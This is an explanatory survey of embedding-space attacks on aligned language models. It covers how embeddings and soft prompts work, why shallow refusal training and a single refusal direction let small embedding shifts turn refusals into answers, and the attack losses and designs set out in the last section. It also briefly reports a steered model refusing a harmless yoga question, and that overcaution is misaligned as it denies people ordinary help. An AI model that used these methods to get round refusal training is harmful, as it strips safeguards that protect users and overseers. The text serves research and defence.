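# Embedding-space attacks on aligned language models, and their relation to benign steering

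## How text becomes embeddings and what refusal training changes

An embedding-space attack is a way to make a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A language model computes with lists of numbers called embeddings, one for each piece of text in the prompt. The attacker sets these numbers directly instead of searching for a clever wording. Embedding steering adjusts the same numbers for a benign purpose, such as making the model's output less harmful. Both require access to the embeddings, which anyone running a downloaded model on their own machine has but a user of a chat website ordinarily lacks.

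### From a string to next-token probabilities

A prompt starts as a string of characters. A program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, typically words, parts of words or single characters, all from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents an interactive teaching tool that splits the prompt "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". The tool runs GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its much larger successors use the same basic design, the transformer.

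The model has a table with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. A token's row is its embedding. In GPT-2 Large, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each embedding has 1,280 numbers, according to *Exploring Large Language Models (LLMs) through interactive Python activities* (2025). Training sets these numbers, and afterwards a token such as "Data" has the same embedding in every prompt.

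Looking up the four tokens gives four rows. Stacked in order, these rows form the prompt embeddings, a matrix X with T rows, one per token, and d columns, where d is the length of an embedding. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, write this as X ∈ ℝ^(T×d). Here T is 4 and d is 1,280, so the prompt is represented by 5,120 numbers.

Everything after that is arithmetic on X. The model adds information about the position of each token and passes the rows through a stack of similar blocks. Within a block, an operation called attention mixes into each row some of the content of the rows before it, and a small network then transforms each row by itself. The numbers that the blocks produce along the way are the model's activations. From the last block's activation for the final row, h, the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into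 probabilities. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, give this step as

p(next token | everything before it) = softmax(W h)

where W is a matrix of trained numbers. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. After "Data visualization empowers", a token like "users" might get a high probability and "Tuesday" a tiny one. The software running the model picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats the calculation. A whole answer comes out this way, one token at a time.

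The text only determines which rows are looked up in the embedding table. The transformer blocks then do arithmetic on those rows, and they can do the same with any matrix of the right width, even if its rows don't appear in the table.

### The space between tokens

Almost none of the possible rows appear in the table. Vocabularies have grown since GPT-2, but not by much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 201,088 tokens for its two open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download. The rows are 2,880 numbers long in those models and 8,192 in Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama, according to the list of models in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026). Saglam and Kalogerias describe the vocabulary as roughly 100,000 points in a space of at least 1,152 dimensions. By comparison, a grid with only two positions along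 each of 1,152 axes would have 2^1152 corners, a number with 347 digits.

A point that matches no token still has a nearest one. The nearest-token region of a token v, which geometers call a Voronoi cell, is the set of points closer to v's embedding than to any other token's:

R(v) = { x : ‖x − e_v‖ < ‖x − e_w‖ for every other token w }

where e_v is the embedding of v. To turn an arbitrary matrix back into text, an observer replaces each row with the token whose region contains it. No step inside the model rounds its input like this. It follows that someone can alter a prompt in a way that the decoded text will not reveal. A sub-lexical change, to adapt Saglam and Kalogerias's word, is a change to an embedding that stays inside its nearest-token region. Shift the row for "Data" slightly and the prompt still decodes to "Data visualization empowers", while the model computes with a different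 matrix and may return different probabilities.

Decoded text can be a poor guide to what a matrix makes a model do. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained blocks of embeddings to make GPT-2 Large carry out a classification task, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, while penalising the embeddings for moving away from an irrelevant text. This text was either the instructions for another task or a random sentence. They tried 62 such texts on five tasks. On four of the tasks, the learned embeddings decoded almost word for word to the irrelevant text (an average overlap score of 94 percent or more), and accuracy fell by about 2 percent or less relative to embeddings trained without the penalty. For one set of film reviews, it fell from 92.4 to 91.9 percent. Overlap was lower on the fifth task, sorting questions, at 86 percent. For texts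 of about four tokens, it stayed below 60 percent if the task was still to work.

Khashabi and colleagues measured closeness by the dot product, which can rank a longer embedding above a nearer one, so their regions are not quite the Voronoi cells defined above. Their tasks also did not involve refusal. Still, the result suggests that a prompt can read as harmless without acting like a harmless prompt.

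### Soft prompts and gradients

A block of learned embeddings like theirs is called a soft prompt. Its rows are added to a prompt and need not match any real tokens. The technique was developed to save storage. People usually adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means further training its weights, the learned numbers that determine its calculations. This required storing a full copy of the model for every task. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) instead froze a Google model called T5 and trained only a few extra rows P, placed in front of the prompt, so that the model received the matrix [P; X]. They called this prompt tuning. With five extra rows, each task requires storing 20,480 numbers, compared with 11 billion for another copy of the largest T5.

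The training itself works by gradients. It needs a loss, a single number that is low when the model gives high probability to the wanted output. The gradient of the loss records, for each adjustable number, how fast the loss would rise or fall if that number went up a little. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the output and finds all of these rates in one pass. Training then moves every adjustable number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

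P ← P − η ∇_P L

with L the loss and η the size of the step, and repeats. In fine-tuning the adjustable numbers are the weights, and in prompt tuning they are the entries of P. The calculation is otherwise the same.

Tokens can't be adjusted in such small steps. Someone limited to text can only replace "Data" with a different token, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 ways to fill ten positions. Li and Liang considered searching over text instructions and judged it computationally challenging. Embeddings can be adjusted gradually, so the search can use gradient descent.

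Li and Liang thought that changing a model's input embeddings alone could not achieve enough. Their method, prefix tuning, places learned numbers in every layer of the model, where they act as what the paper calls "virtual tokens". They tested GPT-2 Medium on turning tables of restaurant data into sentences, using BLEU to measure overlap with human-written references. The model scored 69.7 with a learned prefix and 68.2 with full fine-tuning. When they restricted the learned numbers to the input embeddings, the best score was 62.2.

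Lester and colleagues got a different result with larger models. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, prompt tuning did worse than fine-tuning in the smaller versions of T5 but matched it at 11 billion parameters, about thirty times the size of GPT-2 Medium. At that size, even a single learned row gave strong results. The trend within T5 suggests that size explains much of the difference between the two studies, though they also used different architectures and tasks. Lester and colleagues also looked up the tokens nearest to each learned row. These were often related words, such as "technology", "technologies" and "technological", but the prompts as a whole did not read as instructions.

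All of this requires the model's weights, which include the embedding table. Anyone who has them can pass in any matrix, inspect the activations and run backpropagation. Through a text interface, a user can only send a string and get text back. The provider's tokenizer and embedding table convert the string, so every row of X is the embedding of a real token. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024), a study of embedding-space attacks on open models, attributes researchers' earlier focus on token-level attacks to this limit, since the public mostly uses products like ChatGPT through text. A method can also use access to embeddings without access to gradients. Saglam and Kalogerias change the embeddings and estimate the gradient from repeated forward runs, without backpropagation.

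### What refusal training changes

Pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, does little to teach it to refuse requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested pretrained and aligned versions of two models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the outputs. GPT-4 rated 68.6 percent of the outputs harmful for the pretrained Llama-2-7B and 0 percent for the aligned version. The rates for Google's Gemma-7B were 85.4 percent for the pretrained version and 2.1 percent for the aligned version.

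An aligned model has had further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The part that teaches it to refuse is called refusal training. Developers usually combine two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, including refusals. Preference-based training then raises the probability of answers that people prefer. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model's own sampled answers according to a score derived from human judgments. Another, direct preference optimization, trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

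Refusal training changes the model's weights, and through them the probabilities of what follows a given embedding matrix X. It does not give the model a list of forbidden requests to check, though a provider may put separate filters around the model. A refusal is a likely continuation of one matrix, but a nearby matrix may have a different likely continuation, and embedding-space attacks exploit this.

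Models trained in this way tend either to refuse or to comply, with little in between. One reason is the training itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI traditionally taught its ChatGPT models to comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. The other reason is that a chat model without a reasoning stage begins its answer with its first token, so the choice between refusing and complying has to be made at the boundary between prompt and answer, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Each later token continues the text already there, and a set of instructions is unlikely to begin with "I cannot". The openings vary little. On the 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent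 of the time, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7 percent of the time.

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found that on some prompts this chain largely determines whether the model refuses or complies. They tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers from each chain, then scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The models refused some prompts every time. On others, the standard deviation across all the answers was close to 0.5, which is about the maximum for this scale, so the answers must have been mostly clear refusals or full compliance. Among answers to those prompts that shared a chain of thought, the standard deviation was close to zero, meaning that each chain led to nearly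 the same score every time.

Newer training methods aim for responses between full compliance and bare refusal. Yuan and colleagues describe the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. It scores each answer to a safety-related prompt from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, and rewards the product of the two scores. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. The model gets more by giving general guidance without operational detail, or by declining with reasons and alternatives. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT, OpenAI found this method safer than refusal training for requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe for openly malicious ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places it in a growing body of work that moves beyond bare refusals. Llama 2 and the other models that Schwinn and colleagues attacked are older than this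 approach, and "refuse or comply" is a fair description of them.

### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers under attack, and studies measure it in two ways. The keyword rate is the share of requests whose answers contain no phrase from a fixed list of refusals, such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist". The judge rate is the share whose answers another model classifies as harmful.

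Schwinn and colleagues warn that keyword matching counts a harmful answer as a refusal if it includes an apology, and counts gibberish as a success if it doesn't. General safety advice without an apology would also count as a success, so the keyword rate is a poor measure for GPT-5's style of answer. A judge can avoid these mistakes, but its verdict depends on its instructions, so success rates from different judges may not be comparable. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether each output was safe, while StrongREJECT, the evaluator that Yamaguchi and colleagues used, also grades how specific and convincing an answer is.

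## Why a small change in the embeddings can turn a refusal into an answer

A matrix that a model refuses can lie very close to one that it answers. Some of the reasons apply to embeddings in general, and others come from how developers train models to refuse. They are based on simple mathematics and on measurements, mostly on small models, but using them to explain refusal often involves conjecture.

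### How much control one embedding gives

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, or roughly 2^17, so choosing one token carries about 17 bits. The token's embedding has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each take up 65,536 bits of storage, almost 4,000 times as much. Setting an embedding gives less than 4,000 times as much control as choosing a token, because many different settings of those bits lead to the same output.

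Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much of the storage is usable. The title speaks of activations, but the detailed experiments changed the numbers that come straight out of the embedding table, which are the rows of X. Fort worked with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, mostly from a research family called Pythia. Each trial took a random context and a random string of target tokens. Fort then used gradients to look for a change to the first *a* rows that would make the model produce exactly that string. The longest string that worked half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of rows:

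t_max = κ a

For Pythia-1.4B, κ, the number of output tokens an attacker could control by changing one embedding, was about 128. It fell in proportion when Fort changed only some of the numbers in the embedding, or required one change to work in several contexts at once.

To compare models, Fort converted κ into a ratio of bits. If an embedding has d numbers of p bits and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

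χ = d p / (κ log₂ V)

is the number of stored input bits per bit of output controlled. Pythia-1.4B has 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits in an embedding. These fixed 128 tokens of about 15.6 bits each, or roughly 2,000 bits, which gives a χ of about 16. Across the Pythia models χ lay between 15 and 25, and for Microsoft's Phi-1 it was 49. Less than a tenth of the storage did any work.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) reached a similar figure while studying how much text fits into one embedding. They trained a single-row soft prompt until a frozen model reproduced a given passage. From one such row, Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce 1,568 tokens of a book with at least 99 percent accuracy. The model can guess much of an English passage without the row, so they also measured the information gain, meaning the number of bits by which the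 row reduced the model's total uncertainty about the passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain was about 4,900 bits for book passages and 4,500 for strings of random words, or about 7 percent of the row's storage.

Both studies tested four of the same Pythia models, so their results can be compared. The comparison is loose because Fort used random tokens and counted a length as reached if half the attempts succeeded, while Kuratov and colleagues used random words and required near-perfect accuracy.

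| Model | Numbers in one embedding | Storage in bits | Random tokens dictated (Fort) | Random-word tokens reproduced (Kuratov and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 12,288 | 36 | 65 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 16,384 | 70 | 72 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 128 | 139 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 40,960 | 105 | 141 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | not tested | 792 |

The results are all within a factor of two of each other, but size and storage don't fully determine them. OLMo-1B and Pythia-1.4B have embeddings of the same length and vocabularies of the same size, yet OLMo reproduced book passages of 384 tokens and Pythia only 160. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such differences to better pretraining. If they are right, whoever sets the embeddings has more control over better-trained models.

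Fort also ran a text-based version on the smallest Pythia model, replacing tokens one at a time with whichever did most to produce the target. This took about eight input tokens for each output token. The embedding attack needed only about one twenty-fourth of one token's embedding, so an embedding gave roughly 200 times as much control as a token. Embeddings are powerful because they contain so many numbers to adjust, but they give less control per bit. Controlling one bit of output took about 22 bits of embedding, compared with about 8 bits of token choice. As Fort notes, this makes sense because the model was trained on tokens and not on the other vectors. The true gap per bit may be wider, since the token search was greedy and could easily have missed better combinations.

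Fort hypothesizes that a model becomes vulnerable when the attacker controls more input dimensions than the output has. The measured ratio between embeddings and tokens was within a factor of about 2.6 of the predicted ratio, which is decent support for such a simple theory but does not prove it.

Getting past a refusal probably takes very little of this capacity. Kuratov and colleagues measure text in bits, and the less probable a text is to the model, the more bits it takes to produce. An opening with a probability of one in a million takes about 20 bits, and one with a probability of one in 10^30 takes about 100. A single embedding supplied over 4,500 bits in Llama-3.1-8B. Refusal training would have to make every helpful opening far less probable than one in 10^30 to exceed what one embedding can supply. This is an inference, since neither study used models that had been through refusal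 training.

Both studies also let the vectors move any distance, and Fort leaves changes of limited size to future work. The measurements show how much of a model's output freely chosen embeddings can control, but they don't explain why a small change would be enough.

### Direction and distance

A toy model with two-number embeddings shows how a small change can matter. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the model answers a request when the score

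s = x₁ + x₂ − 1

is positive, and otherwise refuses. The first token scores −1, so the model refuses. A user limited to text can only switch to one of the other tokens, which changes what the prompt says. Someone with access to the embedding can move it from (0, 0) to (0.8, 0.8). The score becomes 0.6 and the model answers. The new point is 1.13 from the first token and 3.30 from each of the others, so it still decodes to the first token.

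This works because the line between refusing and answering need not follow the edges of the nearest-token regions. The positions of the tokens determine those regions, and here the first token's region extends to x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2. The line comes from the model's weights, and in this example it cuts through one of the regions.

With only two dimensions the change still has to be fairly large. Real embeddings have thousands, and there the effects of tiny changes add up. Take a score that is a weighted sum of 4,096 numbers, where each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Raise every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every number with a negative weight by 0.01. Each adjustment moves the score by only 0.001, but all of them push it the same way, and the total is

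4,096 × 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 4.1

This shift has length 0.01 × √4,096 = 0.64. A shift of the same length in a random direction typically moves the score by only about 0.06, because about half of the adjustments push the score up, half push it down, and they mostly cancel. The well-chosen direction is √4,096 = 64 times as effective. This factor grows with the square root of the number of adjustable numbers, so for a prompt of 20 such rows it would be about 286.

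Random noise is a poor test of how stable a refusal is, because a model could refuse under thousands of random shifts of a given length and still answer after one shift of that length in the right direction. Anyone with the weights can find this direction by computing the gradient.

High dimension also makes it easier to stay inside a nearest-token region. A shift δ from token v leaves the region only if it goes more than half of the way towards some other token w. In symbols, the shifted row stays in the region as long as

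δ · (e_w − e_v) < ½ ‖e_w − e_v‖² for every other token w

Only the part of δ that points towards w can make the row decode to w instead of the original token. If a shift of length 0.64 in 4,096 dimensions is unrelated to where the other tokens lie, the part pointing towards any given one is about 0.01. Even the largest among 100,000 tokens would be under 0.05. The row would then still decode to the same token unless another embedding lay within about 0.1 of the original, which is much shorter than the shift. Real embeddings cluster, and a direction that affects the output may well point towards related words, so a real model will have less room for shifts that leave the decoded token unchanged.

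Still, there is some evidence that changes to a prompt's embeddings can alter what an aligned model does even when the embeddings stay inside the regions that decode to the original tokens. Saglam and Kalogerias adjusted prompt embeddings to make aligned models' answers less harmful, and report that the adjusted prompts decoded to the original tokens in every case. This is only indirect evidence for attacks, because the adjustments pushed towards safety.

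An attack doesn't need to change the whole embedding, either. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, varied the share of each embedding that an attacker could change. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, existing defences stopped fewer than half of the attacks when the attacker controlled one thirty-second of the dimensions. That fits Fort's finding that an attacker's control falls in proportion to this share, but is so large to begin with that a small share still leaves more than enough.

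The arithmetic in both toy examples is exact for linear scores. A transformer is not linear, but near any given X it behaves approximately linearly, with the gradient as the weights. The examples don't show how far from X this approximation holds in a real model, or how close a typical refusal is to the boundary.

### What refusal training leaves alone

Training uses only text, so most points in the space, including (0.8, 0.8), never appear in a training example. The model's behaviour at those points depends on how its learned function happens to extend between the points where training corrected it. The function might extend well, and a later section discusses the claim that safety training also makes nearby points safe.

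Refusal training may also leave the model's internal representation of a harmful instruction mostly unchanged and divert the model into a refusal at a late stage, as Easley and Farquhar suspect. They compared these representations before and after one standard training method and found little change. Their own method, which trains the model to represent a harmful instruction like a harmless one, changed them a lot. They call this check loose, and a plot from one comparison can't establish what refusal training does in general.

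The evidence is better on where in the answer the training acts. Qi and colleagues paired each of their 330 harmful instructions with a harmful answer. At each token of the answer, they compared the probabilities that the aligned model and its pretrained counterpart gave to the next token. The difference, measured by KL divergence, was much larger over the first few tokens than later. They call this shallow safety alignment. Once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned Llama and Gemma models continue it much as models with no refusal training do.

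Qi and colleagues also forced the pretrained models to begin their outputs with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the share of harmful outputs from more than half to 2.1 percent for Llama-2-7B and 1.0 percent for Gemma-7B. The models had already learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening. Refusal training can therefore succeed in ordinary use and on most tests by making the opening likely and changing almost nothing else.

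The usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that begin by helping with a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably begins with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning that training could correct.

The weakness appeared when Qi and colleagues filled in the first few tokens of a harmful answer: the aligned models went from almost never producing harmful content to doing so more than half the time. Attacks that add a string of text to the prompt often exploit the same weakness indirectly, by searching for a string that makes an agreeable opening likely. An embedding-space attack can have the same objective but search much more freely. It needs to shift probabilities at a handful of positions, which by the earlier reckoning requires little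 of one embedding.

Developers can make alignment less shallow by changing the training. Qi and colleagues trained models on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. The aligned models then differed from the pretrained ones further into the answer, and were often more robust to common attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged training method with standard direct preference optimization on three models. It measures how strongly training suppresses the tokens of an unsafe answer. Averaged over positions 20 to 100, the suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. The staged models were also harder to attack by supplying the opening of an answer. The results for Llama 2 and the first Gemma may therefore overstate how shallow alignment is in newer models. Even with deeper alignment, an attacker who can change the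 embeddings can target a longer stretch of the answer, though this takes more bits and makes the search harder.

### The refusal direction

Inside the model, too, refusal can depend on surprisingly little. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the fixed tokens that come between the user's instruction and the answer. At each layer and position they subtracted one average from the other:

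r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

This gave many candidate vectors. The researchers tested them on separate instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least. They call its direction the refusal direction.

To see whether the model depends on it, they erased it. If r̂ is r scaled to length one, the operation on an activation x is

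x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

For instance, with r̂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the component r̂ · x is 2, and subtracting 2r̂ from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. Arditi and colleagues removed this component at every layer and position, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests mostly stopped refusing. When they instead added r to the activations at one layer during harmless requests, the models began to refuse those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

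This result matters for embedding-space attacks because one number, r̂ · x, can strongly influence whether a model refuses. Each activation starts as a row of X, and the blocks add to it, so r̂ · x is a function of X and has a gradient with respect to X. An attacker doesn't need to know about the direction r̂, because the gradient of a loss on the output already reflects every computation between the embeddings and the answer.

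It is a conjecture that embedding-space attacks work by lowering this number. The nearest evidence in Arditi and colleagues' paper comes from a study of text, which they describe as preliminary. Strings optimised to defeat refusals interfered with how the refusal direction spreads from one position to another. Optimised embeddings could plausibly do the same, but the text result doesn't show that they do.

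The paper also contains evidence that refusal doesn't depend on one direction alone. Arditi and colleagues built the erasure of the direction into the models' weights and tested them on 159 harmful requests. Qwen 7B answered 79 percent with its usual system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, and 75 percent without it. Llama-2 7B answered 80 percent without its system prompt but only 23 percent with it, so it still refused most requests when the prompt was present. They could not fully explain the difference between the two models by the content of the system prompts.

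Later work has found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including those where the model lacks an ability or the request leaves out necessary detail. The directions differ, though the safety-related ones are closer to each other than to the rest. Steering along any of them still produces much the same trade-off between refusing more bad requests and refusing more good ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that all refusals share a core of internal features, while other features shape the style of each kind. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises research by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, arranged in cones, each able to control refusal.

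These findings count against the literal claim that a model has a single refusal direction, but they give little reason to think refusal is harder to overcome. If many directions can each switch refusal off, an attacker has more options and needs to find only one. Refusal would be harder to overcome if it relied on several independent mechanisms that an attack had to defeat together. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that some components of refusal remain after a direction is erased, which points towards this kind of redundancy.

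An attack can also work while the model's activations still mark the request as harmful. *Minionese* describes a study by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and a separate one for refusal, at the tokens that follow. Some attacks suppressed the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds something similar partway through answers. Its method inserts the tokens that normally open the model's turn into a partly written answer. A simple linear test on the activations at those tokens separates harmful from harmless answers, and does so better as the answer gets longer. The activations at the answer's ordinary words give a much weaker signal. So a model can keep producing a harmful answer while some of its activations clearly indicate that the answer is harmful.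 Turning a refusal into an answer may only require breaking the link between those activations and the output, which is a smaller change than making a harmful request look harmless throughout the network.

### The argument that instructions and data are inseparable

Better training might reduce the weaknesses described so far, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that one weakness is built into the architecture. They study prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions contained in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page it has been asked to summarise. They compare it to the buffer overflow, a classic attack on computers that keep programs and data in the same memory.

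The argument begins with a property that a secure model should have, called Semantic-Faithful Control. Suppose a model receives the developer's trusted instructions s and untrusted text u. If u is replaced with a text u′ that means the same thing, the model must make the same control decisions, such as whether to refuse or whether to use a tool. These decisions may depend on the content of a request but not on its spelling or encoding. A model violates the property if it refuses a request in plain English but grants the same request in a coded form.

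The first part of the proof is about telling trusted text from untrusted text. The word "the" has the same embedding wherever it comes from. In general, if P and Q are the distributions of representations from trusted and untrusted text, and both sources are equally likely, the best possible classifier still makes errors at the rate

½ (1 − TV(P, Q))

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. With a distance of 0.9 the error rate would be 5 percent. The second part points out that attention mixes untrusted rows into the activations that determine refusals, as it must if the model is to respond to them at all. The third is that there are endlessly many ways to encode the same request, while training covers only a finite number. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism within the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful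 Control. They exempt architectures that separate the two kinds of text by design, for instance with separate encoders, with attention that blocks certain paths, or with an outside program that makes the control decisions.

The formula for the error rate is standard and correct, but the argument requires the two distributions to overlap, and Pant and colleagues assume this overlap for the activations inside the network. Activations carry information about position and context, which a lone token's embedding lacks. The developer's text comes first, so if the provider's software prevents users from entering the marker tokens that end it, the boundary can in principle be recovered exactly. The model would still have to be trained to respect that boundary.

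They offer measurements to support the assumption. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they compared the activations for system prompts and user messages using the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.61 at the embeddings, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31, which they read as substantial overlap throughout. But the statistic can't show the kind of overlap the formula requires. Two clouds of points can lie close enough together to have a low discrepancy without sharing any points, and a perfect classifier then exists. They also averaged the activations over each whole text, whereas the argument is about the particular positions where the model makes its decisions.

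A more serious problem is that the proof's last step doesn't follow. The proof shows that correct behaviour on a finite set of encodings doesn't certify correct behaviour on the others, then concludes that the property fails for some pair of encodings. But a model may behave correctly on inputs that nobody tested. For example, a model could look only at the first token of the prompt, which the developer sets, to decide whether to answer every request or refuse every request. It can use the same embedding table for everything and attend to the user's text when it writes an answer, but its decision to refuse never depends on how the user encodes a request. This model would be useless as a safeguard, but it satisfies both the property and the premises of the main theorem. Pant and colleagues have further assumptions that would exclude it, but they say that the main result doesn't need them.

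The argument shows only that finite training and testing, without further analysis of the model, can't guarantee how it will treat every encoding of a request. The same is true of any system that people check only by example. The paper's own behavioural test is consistent with this weaker conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused under all five injection techniques tested. The injected text changed the length and wording of the responses, but Pant and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't violate the property as they define it.

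Embedding-space attacks also fall outside the theorem, which covers untrusted text made of real tokens. An attacker who sets X directly can change the developer's rows as well as the user's, so separating the two kinds of text would not help much. Pant and colleagues mention ASIDE as an example of the separation they want. ASIDE gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer on, but an attacker who controls the numbers after that point can give any row either form.

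The point about finite coverage also applies to embeddings, since a continuum of matrices decodes to the same text and training visits only one of them. But the continuous case allows a guarantee that a list of encodings does not. If a model's score is m below the threshold for answering, and it can change by at most L per unit of distance, then no shift shorter than m/L can produce an answer. In the two-dimensional example, m is 1 and L is √2, so every shift shorter than 0.71 is safe. In the example with 4,096 weights, L is 6.4, so a score of −1 would guarantee safety only within 0.16. A guarantee around each training point is therefore possible in principle, but when the weights stay the same size, the guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

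### What a learned prompt can and cannot make a model do

A soft prompt leaves the model's weights as they were, which limits what it can do. The limit is easiest to see in the first attention step. For each row, attention computes weights a₁, a₂ and so on over the rows it can draw on, and returns the weighted sum of vectors v₁, v₂ and so on calculated from those rows. Call the result o. Now put one learned row in front of the prompt, and suppose that it receives a share α of the attention. The weights have to sum to one, so all the others shrink by the same factor, and the new result is

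o′ = (1 − α) o + α v_p

where v_p is the vector calculated from the learned row. If three words had weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and the learned row takes half of the attention, they end up with 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The first word still counts for three times as much as each of the others. Leaving aside any effect of shifting the prompt's position, the learned row can drown out the prompt or pull the result towards v_p. It can't make this step pay more attention to the second word than to the first.

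This is provable for a single attention step acting on an unchanged prompt, but it doesn't hold for the model as a whole. After the first block, the prompt's rows contain some of v_p, so the attention weights computed from them in the next block can be quite different. The limit also doesn't apply when someone alters the prompt's rows instead of adding new ones, because that changes the weights from the start.

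Earlier experiments gave mixed evidence on how much the limit matters in practice. Embeddings alone did poorly at steering GPT-2 Medium but matched full fine-tuning in the largest T5. In an extreme case, Kuratov and colleagues used a single learned row to make a model produce one particular string of several hundred random words, which no amount of pretraining would have led it to produce. A soft prompt can therefore supply content that the model didn't have, up to the capacity of its rows. But reciting a stored string is a narrow ability, and this experiment gives no reason to think that a learned row could teach a frozen model a new skill.

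To turn a refusal into an answer, a soft prompt only has to bring back an ability the model already has. The model could answer harmful requests before refusal training, and Qi and colleagues' evidence from supplied response openings suggests that much of this ability remained afterwards. That would explain why the task is easy for a method that can't change the weights. This conjecture is reasonable and consistent with all of these results, but none of the experiments isolates it.

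Such a prompt may look innocent because prompts with the same nearest text can do different things. Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts decoded to irrelevant texts and still carried out their tasks. Kuratov and colleagues found that very different vectors can also do the same thing. They trained several vectors for the same 64-token passage, each from a different random start, until every one reproduced it perfectly. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same passage, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was almost never above 0.8, and was often no higher than between vectors for different passages. When they moved in a straight line from one vector to another for the same passage, errors always appeared on the way.

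Two vectors can be close together and have different effects, or far apart and have similar ones, so distance in embedding space is a poor measure of what a vector does. Comparing rows with a list of known attack vectors would probably not help a defender much if attack vectors are as scattered as these.

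## Attacks on refusal through the embeddings

Most embedding-space attacks on refusal minimise the same kind of loss. The attacker picks y, the opening words of a cooperative answer, and looks for a matrix E that makes the model likely to begin with them:

L(E) = −log p(y | E)

Here p(y | E) is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token of y. The attack changes only E, not the model's weights.

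Suppose y has three tokens and an aligned model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.0004 and the loss is 7.8. Raising only the first probability, to 0.9, brings the product to 0.36 and the loss to 1.0. If alignment is as shallow as Qi and colleagues found, most of the loss comes from the first few tokens, and an attack has little else to change. After the opening, the model continues without a target, so the attack succeeds only if the model then provides what the user requested.

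### Three designs

The published attacks differ in which rows of E they change. Some leave the prompt's rows X alone and add a block of learned rows P, a soft prompt fitted to one request, so that the model receives [X; P]. Others fit a single block to N requests at once by minimising the average loss

(1/N) Σ L([Xᵢ; P])

and then reuse the block on requests that played no part in the fitting. A third group adds no rows. These attacks change the prompt's own rows, so that the model receives X + Δ, and they may penalise the size of Δ to keep the altered prompt close to the original.

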